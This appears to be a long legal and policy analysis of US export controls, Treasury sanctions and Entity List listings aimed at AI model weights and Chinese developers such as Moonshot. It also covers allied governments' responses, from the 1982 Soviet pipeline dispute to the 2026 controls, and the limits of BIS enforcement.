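A listing would not clearly stop distillation either. BIS concluded in a 2014 opinion that using software online is not an export of it. Under that opinion, a listed developer could keep querying American models unless BIS returned to its June 2026 theory or the American companies refused to serve it. Anthropic already refuses to serve Chinese-owned firms under its terms.

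A listing also covers only the companies it names. The rule extending listings to half-owned affiliates is suspended until 10 January 2027. Until then, a Singapore subsidiary that BIS has not named may receive items that its listed parent may not, provided it doesn't pass them on. That is why BIS gave Megaspeed's Singapore and Thai companies separate entries. The law firm Fenwick notes that Treasury already applies a 50 percent rule to the companies it sanctions.

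### Treasury sanctions

Treasury's strongest sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the President restrict foreign dealings after declaring a national emergency. When Treasury "blocks" a company, Americans must freeze any of its property they hold. They may not pay it, supply it, buy from it or work for it without a Treasury license.

Blocking would end American subscriptions to Moonshot's paid service, whose revenue has reportedly tripled since Kimi K3 came out, according to Sharma. It would also hurt the company outside the United States. The ban would not bind a bank in Brazil, but if that bank paid Moonshot in dollars, the American bank handling the transfer would have to freeze the money. Many sanctions programs also let Treasury block foreigners who give a blocked company material support.

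The government may already have a legal basis for sanctions. An emergency order from 2015 covers significant theft of trade secrets by cyber means, and a 2022 law, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, requires sanctions on foreigners responsible for some serious thefts of trade secrets. It is difficult to show that distillation took a trade secret. The answers Anthropic sells to any paying customer are hardly secret, but the reasoning behind them is more likely to qualify because the company tries to conceal it.

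### Whether weights are informational materials

Congress exempted informational materials from IEEPA in 1988 and widened the exemption in 1994. The President may not use the act to regulate, "directly or indirectly", trade in "information or informational materials", whether commercial or not and regardless of format. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs, CD-ROMs and news wire feeds (50 U.S.C. 1702(b)(3)). The exemption does not cover some exports under national-security controls, but that exception does not affect imports, such as an American's download from Beijing.

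No court has decided whether the exemption covers model weights. In ordinary language, a file of numbers that a model has learned is information, and the statute's list of examples is not complete. The exemption also doesn't depend on whether the material is speech, so weights could be exempt even if Rozenshtein is right that the First Amendment does not protect them. But people read, watch or listen to almost everything on the list, whereas they use weights as a tool. Treasury's regulations also treat some software differently from books and films.

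Two court decisions from 2020 favour a broad reading of IEEPA's exemption for informational materials. President Trump had used IEEPA to ban new downloads of TikTok, and federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked restrictions on the app because they would indirectly regulate the videos users shared. But the judges were protecting the videos and did not have to decide whether the app itself was informational material.

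Treasury's treatment of Tornado Cash, a program for hiding the origin of cryptocurrency, is a closer comparison. After sanctioning it in August 2022, Treasury told Americans they could still copy, publish and teach with its open-source code. A federal appeals court held in 2024 that the parts of the program nobody could change were not property that Treasury could block. Moonshot has a stronger claim to own Kimi K3, since it sets license terms for the file. Even so, it would be odd for Treasury to forbid copying a language model after allowing people to copy the code of a sanctioned money-laundering tool.

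The exemption probably protects downloading published weights, though a cautious bank might not rely on it. It is much less likely to protect dealings with the developer, because Treasury exempts only material that is "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction. In *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), an appeals court accepted that limit and upheld the conviction of an engineer who had sold chemical-industry software and services to Iranians. If Moonshot were sanctioned, an American therefore could not safely commission a custom version of Kimi K3 or pay the company for support.

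Kimi K3's license requires large hosts to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. If Moonshot were added to the Entity List, they could still sign that agreement and pay the fee. Under blocking sanctions, they would have to argue that the fee was an exempt royalty for an existing work, and the exemption would not cover any promise of technical help or future models.

Congress could remove the uncertainty by passing a separate statute, to which IEEPA's exemption would not apply. It did this in 2024 with the law forcing TikTok's sale.

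### From DeepSeek to Kimi K3

In 2025 the interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List. The administration then held off to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, according to a Reuters report of 17 June 2026 summarised in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). A senior State Department official had said that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations. Asked about the report, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" (*US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek*, Global Times, 2026).

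Axios reports that officials considered three other measures in 2025. The first was a public warning about Chinese laboratories from the National Security Agency and a White House cyber office. The second was an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. For the third, the Commerce Department circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over technology supply chains. Officials who feared stifling innovation stopped all three.

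The supply-chain powers are best suited to restricting use inside the United States. In June 2024 Commerce used them to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans or updating it, though people could keep the copies they had. A similar rule could stop an American cloud company from offering Kimi K3. But these powers also rest on IEEPA, so the cloud company could invoke the same exemption.

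A president can use an executive order like the hosting order to set conditions for federal contractors, but not to give victims of a breach a new right to sue. No host can honestly guarantee the security of any large model, American or Chinese, so the order's requirement that hosts do so would amount to a ban if Commerce enforced it literally.

These ideas returned when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. By 20 July, Axios was reporting renewed momentum for a ban, partly because some of its opponents had left the White House. On 22 July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling American models and obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", Sharma reports. Moonshot released the weights anyway on 27 July.

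The technology industry mostly objected. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and over 230 other companies and organisations backed an open letter dated 24 July that warned against "premature restrictions on open models" (reproduced in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). The total passed 270 by 3 August. Google and OpenAI joined, although they mostly sell closed models. Anthropic, the company Moonshot had allegedly copied, did not sign.

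The letter doesn't mention China, sanctions or the Entity List, so it is weaker evidence of opposition to a Moonshot listing than the headlines suggested. Individual executives were more direct. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use Chinese models (TechCentral.ie, *US v China*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that "having more models is a good thing" (Fortune, 2026).

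The White House left open models out of its testing framework in August, but Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes the question of what to do about Chinese ones as "far from resolved". *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that, as of 15 October, the government had listed no Chinese open-weight developer over distillation. The firms listed in late November were data-centre and technology companies in Southeast Asia. No hosting order is publicly known either. The limits Congress has enacted concern the government's own systems and purchases, such as the December 2025 requirement to remove DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems within 30 days.

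### The evidence on distillation

Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reports that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's answers had gone into Kimi K3. AI researchers disagreed about whether the timing allowed it. Because of the June shutdown, Fable had been available for only about 18 days when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. That is too short for the main training run of a model this size, but long enough to collect answers and use them in a final round of fine-tuning.

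Anthropic published more detail about earlier models. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot. If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, Moonshot's share comes to

3.4 × 10⁶ × 2,000 = 6.8 × 10⁹ tokens.

DeepSeek trained V3 on more than 2,000 times as many. Distillation on this scale can't replace the main training run, but it could still matter a good deal for skills such as coding, which developers often teach with relatively few, carefully chosen examples. Anthropic's figures come from its own logs, so outsiders cannot check who was behind the accounts.

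Moonshot had not publicly addressed the allegation about Nvidia chips by late July. DeepSeek had answered an earlier charge that it copied OpenAI. In material accompanying its 2025 *Nature* paper on the R1 model, DeepSeek said it had not deliberately trained the underlying V3 base model on synthetic data, but that the web pages in its training data included many answers generated by OpenAI's models. That explanation is plausible for a model trained on much of the public internet, but it does not address the accounts that Anthropic described.

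The government's first response was cooperative. In April 2026 Kratsios issued a memo promising to share information with American developers, help them detect extraction and look for ways to hold offenders to account, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026). Anthropic has since added its own safeguards. Zhou reports that these October measures cut the reasoning that outsiders could extract by 90 to 99 percent, but also reduced revenue and caused some disruption for legitimate users. These are the company's figures, but unlike a listing, such defences act on the copying itself.

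Two proposals in Congress, neither of which is law, would restrict what the government buys. The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software that relies on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's draft defence act for 2027 would apply a similar ban at the Pentagon to models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and others, and to models "substantially derived" from them by fine-tuning, merging or distillation. A contractor that trained an American model partly on Kimi K3's answers would need to know how much training on those answers makes a model "substantially derived". Neither proposal would punish Moonshot for distilling Claude or stop a private hospital from using Kimi K3.

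### Whether to list a developer whose product is public

Nobody can withdraw Kimi K3, but supporters of a listing can still want to slow its successor. A listing would make it harder for Moonshot to buy American servers and software. It might also stop Moonshot from using the allowance for small chip rentals abroad, if BIS treated Moonshot as the end user of the rented chips. And it would serve as a warning to other developers that they could be penalized for copying American models or using diverted chips.

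Z.ai's experience suggests that a developer can withstand a listing. Since BIS listed it, the company has gone public and kept releasing strong models, and Americans have still been able to use its work. Z.ai might have done better without the listing, though, and a listing could hurt Moonshot more if it depends more on foreign suppliers.

American users would lose out mainly because many companies, out of caution, would drop a listed developer's model even though the rules let them keep it. Companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap and nearly as good as the best American ones. One person familiar with the government's discussions told Axios that the real pressure was "slower and more durable" than a ban, through procurement rules and threats of listing. Some officials may want companies to be this cautious. But an American start-up that dropped the model would pay more than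 a competitor in Singapore that kept using it, and attackers who had already downloaded it would be unaffected. American alternatives, such as the 501-billion-parameter open-weight model that the American start-up Reflection AI released in October, would soften the loss.

Commercial interests explain some of the disagreement. Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, accuses the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". Nvidia and the cloud companies earn money when more people run open models.

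Listing China's best-known AI companies could put China's recent trade concessions at risk, along with talks on AI safety. BIS suspended its affiliates rule in November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China, as Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains, and China paused new controls on rare earths. A year later, both governments extended parts of the truce by two months. Beijing's extension keeps its export controls on 16 American entities suspended, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). However, if the committee was right in 2025 that DeepSeek endangered national security, the truce has not reduced that danger.

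The allegation about chips is a better ground for listing Moonshot than the allegation of distillation. BIS has long used the list against diversion, and evidence of an unlawful purchase would justify denying the company further supplies. Distillation may be a breach of contract or even theft, but the list restricts shipments of goods and technology and is poorly suited to addressing it. With the evidence published so far, a listing would punish Moonshot mostly for an accusation that outsiders cannot test.

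### Blacklisting in Cases B and C

If BIS listed the Chinese company in Case B, the company's published weights would stay outside the EAR and Americans could still download them. The Malaysian data centre would probably need a license to order even one new American chip for the company, whatever the total computing power. If Treasury blocked the company instead, an American cloud provider would have to stop serving it at once. A Malaysian provider could in principle continue serving the company, but it would struggle to collect payment in dollars and might face sanctions itself.

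A listing would do less in Case C, where the company already trains in China on Huawei's chips. The company would lose American laptops, private software and similar supplies, but it could replace most of them. Under blocking sanctions, it would also lose American customers and much of its dollar business. A hospital in Boston could probably still download the model under the informational-materials exemption, but it could not hire the developer to adapt the model to patient records.

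## How allied governments respond

Many of these controls apply to companies that have no office in the United States, in countries whose governments never agreed to them. Those governments can accept the controls, negotiate an exemption, protest, or order their companies to disobey. Most of their legal arguments predate AI, and European governments used nearly all of them in a 1982 dispute over a gas pipeline.

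### Whether a chip's origin is a sufficient link

Under international law, a state needs some link to the conduct it regulates. Governments generally accept two kinds. The territorial principle lets a state regulate conduct within its territory, and the nationality principle lets it regulate its own citizens and companies anywhere. Two other principles, both covering acts abroad, are more controversial. The protective principle applies to acts that threaten a state's security, such as forging its passports. The effects doctrine applies to acts that do direct and substantial harm inside the state, such as fixing the prices of goods sold there.

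Some American controls are easy to justify on grounds of territory or nationality. A file sent abroad from a server in Virginia leaves American territory, and an American engineer in Hangzhou is still an American national. The foreign direct product rules are much harder to justify. If a French company trains a model in France and sends it to a bank in Brazil, the only American link is the origin of the chips used to train it.

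European governments have said formally that the American origin of goods or technology is not enough to give the United States jurisdiction over them abroad. The European Communities' *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982) argued that "Goods and technology do not have any nationality", and that no known rule lets a state regulate people abroad because of the goods they hold. It cited rulings by courts in Hong Kong and Antwerp that US jurisdiction over American goods ended once a ship had unloaded them in another country.

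The United States argues that anyone who buys a controlled chip accepts the conditions attached to it. This argument has some merit, since European governments also make foreign arms buyers promise not to resell without permission, and most states have lived with American controls on reexports since the Cold War. But a promise about a chip covers only the chip, while the January 2025 rule covered a new product that the buyer had made with it. The Dutch government has never claimed authority over every model trained on Nvidia's best chips, though the same reasoning would allow it to, because TSMC makes those chips with lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML.

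Washington has a better argument now than it had in 1982, because BIS justifies the rules on chips and models by national security. In 1982 it relied on the foreign-policy part of its export law, so the Europeans could reply that it had not claimed a threat to its security. However, the protective principle as the Europeans stated it covers only acts that developed legal systems generally treat as crimes, and sending a language model to a bank is not one. The effects doctrine might support a control on giving a model to Russian hackers, who could use it against American hospitals, but it can hardly support a control on transfers to any location in the world.

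Defenders of broad jurisdiction can cite the *Lotus* case of 1927. The Permanent Court of International Justice let Turkey try a French ship's officer for a collision on the high seas, reasoning that states may generally act unless a rule forbids it. Many lawyers now think a state needs more than the absence of a prohibition, and the American Law Institute's 2018 restatement of foreign relations law requires a "genuine connection" between the state and what it regulates. American design and equipment may well be such a connection for the chips, but the connection to the weights looks too weak, at least for a worldwide rule. No international court is known to have decided either point.

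The United States may also regret claiming broad authority over exports from other countries when others do the same. In October 2025 China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export some products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, even if the rare earths made up only 0.1 percent of a product's value. China suspended the rule a month later. A government that accepts the US claim over chips would find it harder to object when China applies the same reasoning to magnets.

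### The Soviet pipeline dispute

In December 1981 Poland's communist government declared martial law, and President Reagan held the Soviet Union responsible. At the end of the month he banned American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, which was about to build a pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. European companies had already signed contracts to supply the project. A Congressional Research Service brief (1982) reported the European view that orders for this and other Soviet pipelines could reach $10 billion to $15 billion by the mid-1980s, enough to decide whether some industries prospered or went into recession.

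The ban stopped General Electric from selling parts for the turbines that pump the gas, but the French company Alsthom had a license to make the same parts. On 22 June 1982, the Commerce Department extended the rules to cover such cases. As *Economic sanctions and U.S. strategic and foreign policy* explains, the amended rules covered foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled, and foreign goods made with technology licensed from a company under American jurisdiction. They applied even if the technology had left the United States years before, as long as the European company still paid royalties for it or had agreed by contract to follow American export rules.

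In their reply, the European Communities complained that European companies were being "pressed into service to carry out U.S. trade policy". They dismissed companies' contractual promises because a private company cannot waive the limits that international law places on a foreign state. They pointed out that American law forbids American companies to join other countries' boycotts. They also objected that the rules broke lawfully signed contracts without compensation. The United States had let existing contracts run when it stopped selling grain to the Soviet Union. The Communities predicted that the ban would fail because existing Soviet pipelines had enough spare capacity to deliver the first gas.

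Britain used the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, which it had passed mainly in response to American antitrust cases. The Act lets a minister forbid companies in Britain from obeying a foreign measure that threatens British trading interests. On 2 August 1982 the trade secretary, Lord Cockfield, ordered four companies, including the turbine maker John Brown, to ignore the American ban.

Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texan company, had compressors ready for the pipeline, but its parent had told it not to ship them. On 23 August the French government used its power to requisition goods and services and ordered the company to deliver them. Three compressors left Le Havre three days later. The Commerce Department immediately barred Dresser France from receiving American goods and technology. The parent company also cut off the French engineers' access to a computer in Pittsburgh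 that held design data they needed for other customers. Commerce then penalised John Brown and companies in Italy and West Germany.

A Dutch court refused to recognise the American ban. Sensor Nederland, an American-owned company, had agreed to supply a French buyer with 2,400 strings of geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground, for use in the Soviet Union. When Sensor pulled out, the district court in The Hague found that no ground of jurisdiction supported the American rule and ordered Sensor to deliver. Sensor's link to the United States was its ownership, so the judgment only indirectly supports a French developer whose link is the chips it uses.

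Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November 1982, less than five months after extending them. He said the allies had agreed on a tougher common policy towards Soviet trade, but the French government said the same day that it was not party to any such agreement. Siberian gas was flowing to Western Europe by 1984. In 1985 Congress limited presidents' power to use foreign-policy controls to break existing contracts.

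The Europeans won mainly because their governments stayed united and their companies already had most of what they needed. But Dresser France lost its American supplies the same day it obeyed French law.

### Responses short of defiance

Most companies comply with US export controls and object later, so their governments never have to decide whether to resist the controls. A company that defies BIS risks its own supplies for a principle that matters more to its government. In May 2020, TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei after BIS extended its rules, and Taiwan's government did not try to prevent it.

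A government can also adopt similar controls and ask for an exemption. When BIS applied direct product rules to Russia in February 2022, it exempted exports from 32 countries that were imposing similar restrictions: the EU members, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. South Korea was not among them, but it announced its own controls within days, and BIS then exempted it too. Korean exporters could then deal with their own government instead of applying to BIS.

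Agreement on chipmaking tools took longer. After the United States restricted its own toolmakers in October 2022, Japan and the Netherlands negotiated for months and introduced licensing in the summer of 2023. In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its licensing to two older ASML machines that the United States had been controlling. It now decides ASML's applications to export them, though it may well reach the same decisions as BIS would have. The December 2024 direct product rule for chipmaking equipment exempted Japan and the Netherlands but not Israel, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea or Taiwan.

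The January 2025 rule gave its 18 partner countries easier treatment without requiring each of them to control weights. A government outside the group could double its national chip allowance by signing a technology security agreement with Washington.

Allied governments can also object publicly or bring a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO), as China did over the chip controls in December 2022. Objecting is easier than other responses but usually achieves less. The United States maintains that WTO judges may not review its national-security decisions, and the WTO has had no working appeals body since 2019, so an ally would probably gain little from a case except publicity.

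### Laws that forbid compliance

The EU's main law against foreign sanctions is its 1996 blocking statute, a response to American measures on Cuba, Iran and Libya. It forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex, bars European courts from enforcing those laws, and lets companies sue for their losses. The annex does not list the EAR, so a French developer who obeys BIS does not break the statute. The European Commission could add an American rule on weights to the annex, as it added American sanctions on Iran in 2018.

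The French oil company Total left a large Iranian gas project despite the EU's blocking statute, because it depended on American banks and investors. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a dispute between an Iranian bank and a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, which did about half of its business in the United States. The court confirmed that the statute forbids companies to comply with the US sanctions it covers, even if no American official has asked them to. But it also told national judges to weigh the losses a company would suffer by keeping the contract. A developer that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips could similarly argue that defying US export controls would cause it heavy losses.

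Britain's Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 is more flexible, because a minister can use it against any foreign measure that damages British trading interests. A British company would still face the same problem, since the government can order it to ignore BIS but can't supply the chips.

Since December 2023 the EU has also had an anti-coercion instrument, which it can use when a foreign government applies trade or investment measures to pressure the EU or a member state into a policy choice. The member states must first agree by a qualified majority that coercion exists, and the EU must try to negotiate. It can then respond with tariffs or restrictions on services, public contracts and intellectual property. A worldwide US rule on weights would not obviously count as coercion, because it restricts companies and does not require a government to change its policy. A threat to cut off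 a member state's chips unless that state controlled weights would come much closer. The EU is not known to have used the instrument.

### The split in the single market

The EU objected to the AI Diffusion Rule on the day BIS announced it. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were among the 18 favoured partners, and those left out included Poland, Austria and Greece. *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". Members of the European Parliament (2025) complained that the rule divided member states into tiers and endangered the common European approach to AI. *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, warned that leading companies would find it harder to build data centres in countries outside the favoured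 group, and that those countries might have to import the most advanced models.

These complaints were mostly about chips, but the control on weights would have split the market too. EU law lets companies send nearly all dual-use technology from one member state to another without a license. The BIS exception would have let the French company in Case A send its private weights to Berlin, but not to a customer in Warsaw. Because the exception depended on where a company had its headquarters, it would have covered the French company's own subsidiary in Warsaw.

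The EU objected in January 2025 to conditions on its chips, but the dispute faded in May, when the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the rule. By the summer the EU was negotiating over the conditions. In an August joint statement on trade with the United States, it said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to adopt security requirements in line with American ones. The United States promised in return to try to make such exports easier.

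### Reactions to the June 2026 shutdown

The order on Anthropic's models cut off every ally at once. Two days later, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). He objected to unequal treatment rather than to jurisdiction, which makes sense because the models belonged to an American company. The EU then opened talks with the White House. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) notes that the EU's cybersecurity agency was among those that had lost access.

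The order came just before a G7 summit in Evian, France. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset". Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that President Macron led talks at the summit with leaders and technology executives on supplying the models through trusted partners. Lutnick withdrew the order less than two weeks later, but he cited Anthropic's commitments, so it is unclear whether the allies' pressure helped.

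Many politicians concluded that Europe needs its own models. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) called the shutdown the arrival of the "kill switch" Europeans had long feared, and noted that Adobe had suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 because of an American executive order. The council warned that keeping data and computers on French soil would not stop Washington from switching off an American service. Dresser France had similarly lost access to its American parent company's computer in 1982.

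AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) took a calmer view, arguing that the immediate harm was small because other models could do most of the same work and European public services did not yet depend on Fable. It quoted Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, as saying that Europe was "better off without these models" because of their security risks. That is hard to accept as general advice, since defenders need strong models to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do.

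Japan, whose government and some banks had been using Mythos, reacted more quietly in public. At a press conference on 16 June, a reporter mentioned that the finance minister had already posted online that her ministry's understanding with its American counterpart was unchanged (Financial Services Agency, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki*, 2026). The Daiwa Institute of Research (2026) urged Japan to take part while Washington was still drafting safety standards, buy from more suppliers and develop its own AI. It doubted that restricting one supplier works when other companies' models and Chinese open models can do most of the same work. In South Korea, the broadcaster SBS asked in the headline of a report by Kim, *Mythos Export Controls?* (2026), whether the United States saw its allies as enemies.

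### The five countries named in November 2026

The five countries in the November rule on chips are Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Thailand is a treaty ally of the United States, and Brazil has the formal status of a major non-NATO ally. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that if countries "tolerate evasion" of the rule, it may restrict imports from them, require more licenses for chips, lower their standing in the export rules, or blacklist companies involved. BIS did not define tolerating evasion, so a government can't easily tell how much enforcement would satisfy Washington.

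Malaysia has the most to lose, having attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. On 18 November its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply with US chip rules, but said Malaysia had received no evidence of any tenant reexporting chips illegally. "We cannot simply accuse," he said in AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The government later ordered its 117 approved data-centre projects not to deal with Megaspeed and the six other blacklisted firms. Johari also asked Washington for the names of companies that import Nvidia chips, because Malaysian officials don't have complete records of them, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). The request was reasonable, because BIS had threatened to punish countries for evasion that might be detectable only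 from American sellers' records.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set a limit on this cooperation on 1 December, when he told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would not stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing there and making chips for their own markets. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), he described the condition as requiring American companies to export chips made in Malaysia only to the United States. The November rule does not require this, so he may have been talking about wider trade negotiations.

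Singapore said it was talking with Washington about "trusted access" for its companies. Its ministries added that they "do not condone companies using their association with Singapore to circumvent" other countries' laws, as quoted in AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). The wording commits Singapore to enforcing its own laws, but not to treating every breach of the EAR as a crime there.

Brazil's government said it was assessing the effects. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, thinks the rule could affect the federal government's purchase of a supercomputer, as well as private data centres that Brazil encourages through its Redata programme. BIS never explained why it chose Brazil. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests the reason may be a project at the port of Pecém, where TikTok plans a data centre.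 If so, BIS imposed a license requirement on the whole country because of one Chinese-owned customer, which the rule on data centres alone could have covered.

### Whether any ally controls weights

No American ally is known to have a control written for model weights. The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation covers software and technology, including files sent electronically, but it normally requires a license only for items on its list. The September 2025 update to that list added quantum computers, some advanced chips and more chipmaking equipment, but no entry for weights. A specialized model might still fall under an older entry, for example if it were technology for developing a controlled chip.

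Under the regulation, a national authority can also require a license for an unlisted item that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, or to some military uses in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter who knows of such a use must report it. A French developer with an order for its model from a Russian missile factory would therefore have to tell the authorities, even though the model is unlisted.

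The EU control list, like the EAR, does not cover published weights. The EU defines the public domain in almost the same words as the American test, but adds that copyright restrictions do not take software or technology out of the public domain. This makes it easier to treat weights with a restrictive license as published, a point the American text does not address.

The United Kingdom's list is separate but similar. In April 2024 the government added its own controls on quantum technology, some semiconductor technology and 3D printing of metals. It did not add AI model weights, though its controls on weapons and military uses could cover a particular transfer of them.

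Both could act quickly. Article 9 of the EU regulation lets a member state control unlisted items for public security, and France used it in 2024 to control quantum computers and advanced chip technology. Countries have turned to national lists partly because the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 member states agree on a common list by consensus, includes Russia.

Even a European control on weights would reach much less far than the American rule of 2025. EU law mainly regulates exports from EU territory and has no general equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. If a developer in Singapore trained a model on chips containing European technology, the EU would claim no power to require a license for exporting the model's weights.

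### Partners gained and customers lost

Supporters of broad controls can cite many governments that followed the United States. South Korea adopted restrictions on Russia within days of not receiving an exemption. In June 2025 Taiwan put Huawei on its own control list, five years after TSMC stopped supplying the company. A month later Malaysia began requiring a permit to export American AI chips, and its orders to data centres in November 2026 went further.

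Governments would have taken some of these steps without American pressure. European governments wanted to punish Russia for invading Ukraine and were already preparing sanctions, and Taiwan has its own reasons to fear China's military. Malaysia is the clearest example of that pressure working, since it has no quarrel with Beijing and earns a great deal from Chinese customers. But Malaysia agreed only to police chips, and no country on the list has agreed to control models.

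The opposing argument is that customers leave suppliers whose service might be cut off. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, in late 2024 to about 61 percent among the top models in 2026. It also describes what followed the June order. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

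These figures show that customers have alternatives, but not how many left because of export controls. Training a large model takes more than a day, so the June order can explain how these releases were advertised but not why the models were built. Chinese models had been gaining users long before June because they are cheap and good, as AI Frontiers also notes. OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare prices and switch, while many large companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

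Export controls on satellites have a longer history. In 1999 the United States began to treat commercial satellites as munitions, which kept any satellite with American parts off Chinese rockets. The European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space responded by selling satellites that it advertised as free of American parts, and Chinese rockets launched several of them. American companies complained for years about lost sales, and in 2013 Congress let the president relax the rules.

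American pressure on allies is likely to work much better through chips than through models, because chips are harder to replace. A data centre in Johor has no good substitute for Nvidia's chips, especially since BIS has warned against using Huawei's, so Malaysia has a strong reason to cooperate. But a bank in Johor that loses access to an American model can download a Chinese one the same afternoon. If the US used its allies' dependence on American chips to require licenses for weights made in their countries, it would make their models less reliable for customers, who could then choose a Chinese model with no such requirement.

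### Case A from the French side

The French government currently has nothing to contest, because the company can generally send its private weights abroad without BIS's permission, and French law does not list them as controlled items. The government could still intervene for its own reasons if the company planned to send the weights to a Russian weapons maker.

If BIS brought back the January 2025 rule and refused the company a license to send its weights to the Brazilian bank, France could repeat its 1982 position. It would probably be right on the law, because a French company would be sending a French product from French territory. France could order the company to deliver the weights, as it ordered Dresser France to deliver its compressors, and a file is even easier to send than a compressor.

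Training a model of this size takes about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for a little over three months, and a competitive developer needs newer chips every year or two. If BIS cut off the company's chip supply because it served one Brazilian customer, its next model would be at risk. Adding the rule to the EU's blocking statute would not solve this problem, because the company would risk a penalty in France if it obeyed BIS and would still risk losing its chip supply if it did not.

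France would do better to object formally, so that nobody could later say it had accepted the American theory, and then negotiate an exemption. In return, it could offer a narrow national control on the largest private models under Article 9, with no license required for transfers within the EU or for published weights. The company would then apply in Paris, where officials would be more likely to approve the Brazilian bank. But France would have to control its own models in a way it would not otherwise have wanted, and other EU members might object if only French companies got the exemption.

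Meanwhile the company could serve the bank over the internet from its own servers, which the 2025 rule allowed without a license. If BIS asked for records of the training run, the company would have to consider a 1968 French law that restricts giving sensitive commercial or technical documents to foreign authorities. Since 2022, companies have also had to report such requests to a government office, which advises them on how to respond.

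## Where enforcement breaks down

A French minister could order a company to ignore BIS, but most violations involving weights would never lead to a dispute between governments, because US officials would not learn of them. To punish a violation, BIS has to learn that it happened, prove who sent what to whom, and reach someone who can pay a fine or go to prison.

Suppose the Emirati company in Case D sends its fine-tuned American model to a Chinese company on the Entity List without a license. The file is probably still an American item, so the law is about as clear here as it is for any weights abroad, but BIS would still find the case hard to bring.

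### Agents, budgets and fines

Kessler (2026) told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that in July 2026 the enforcement unit of BIS had 299 positions, 25 officials stationed overseas and $122 million for the year. He said his staff had "more cases and leads than they can handle", and asked for 669 positions, 65 officials overseas and $301 million.

BIS had only 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). The Heritage Foundation's older essay *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* describes a single officer covering all of Southeast Asia and Australia, even though smugglers move many AI chips through that region. The bill outlined in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would give the whole bureau $414.2 million but is not yet law.

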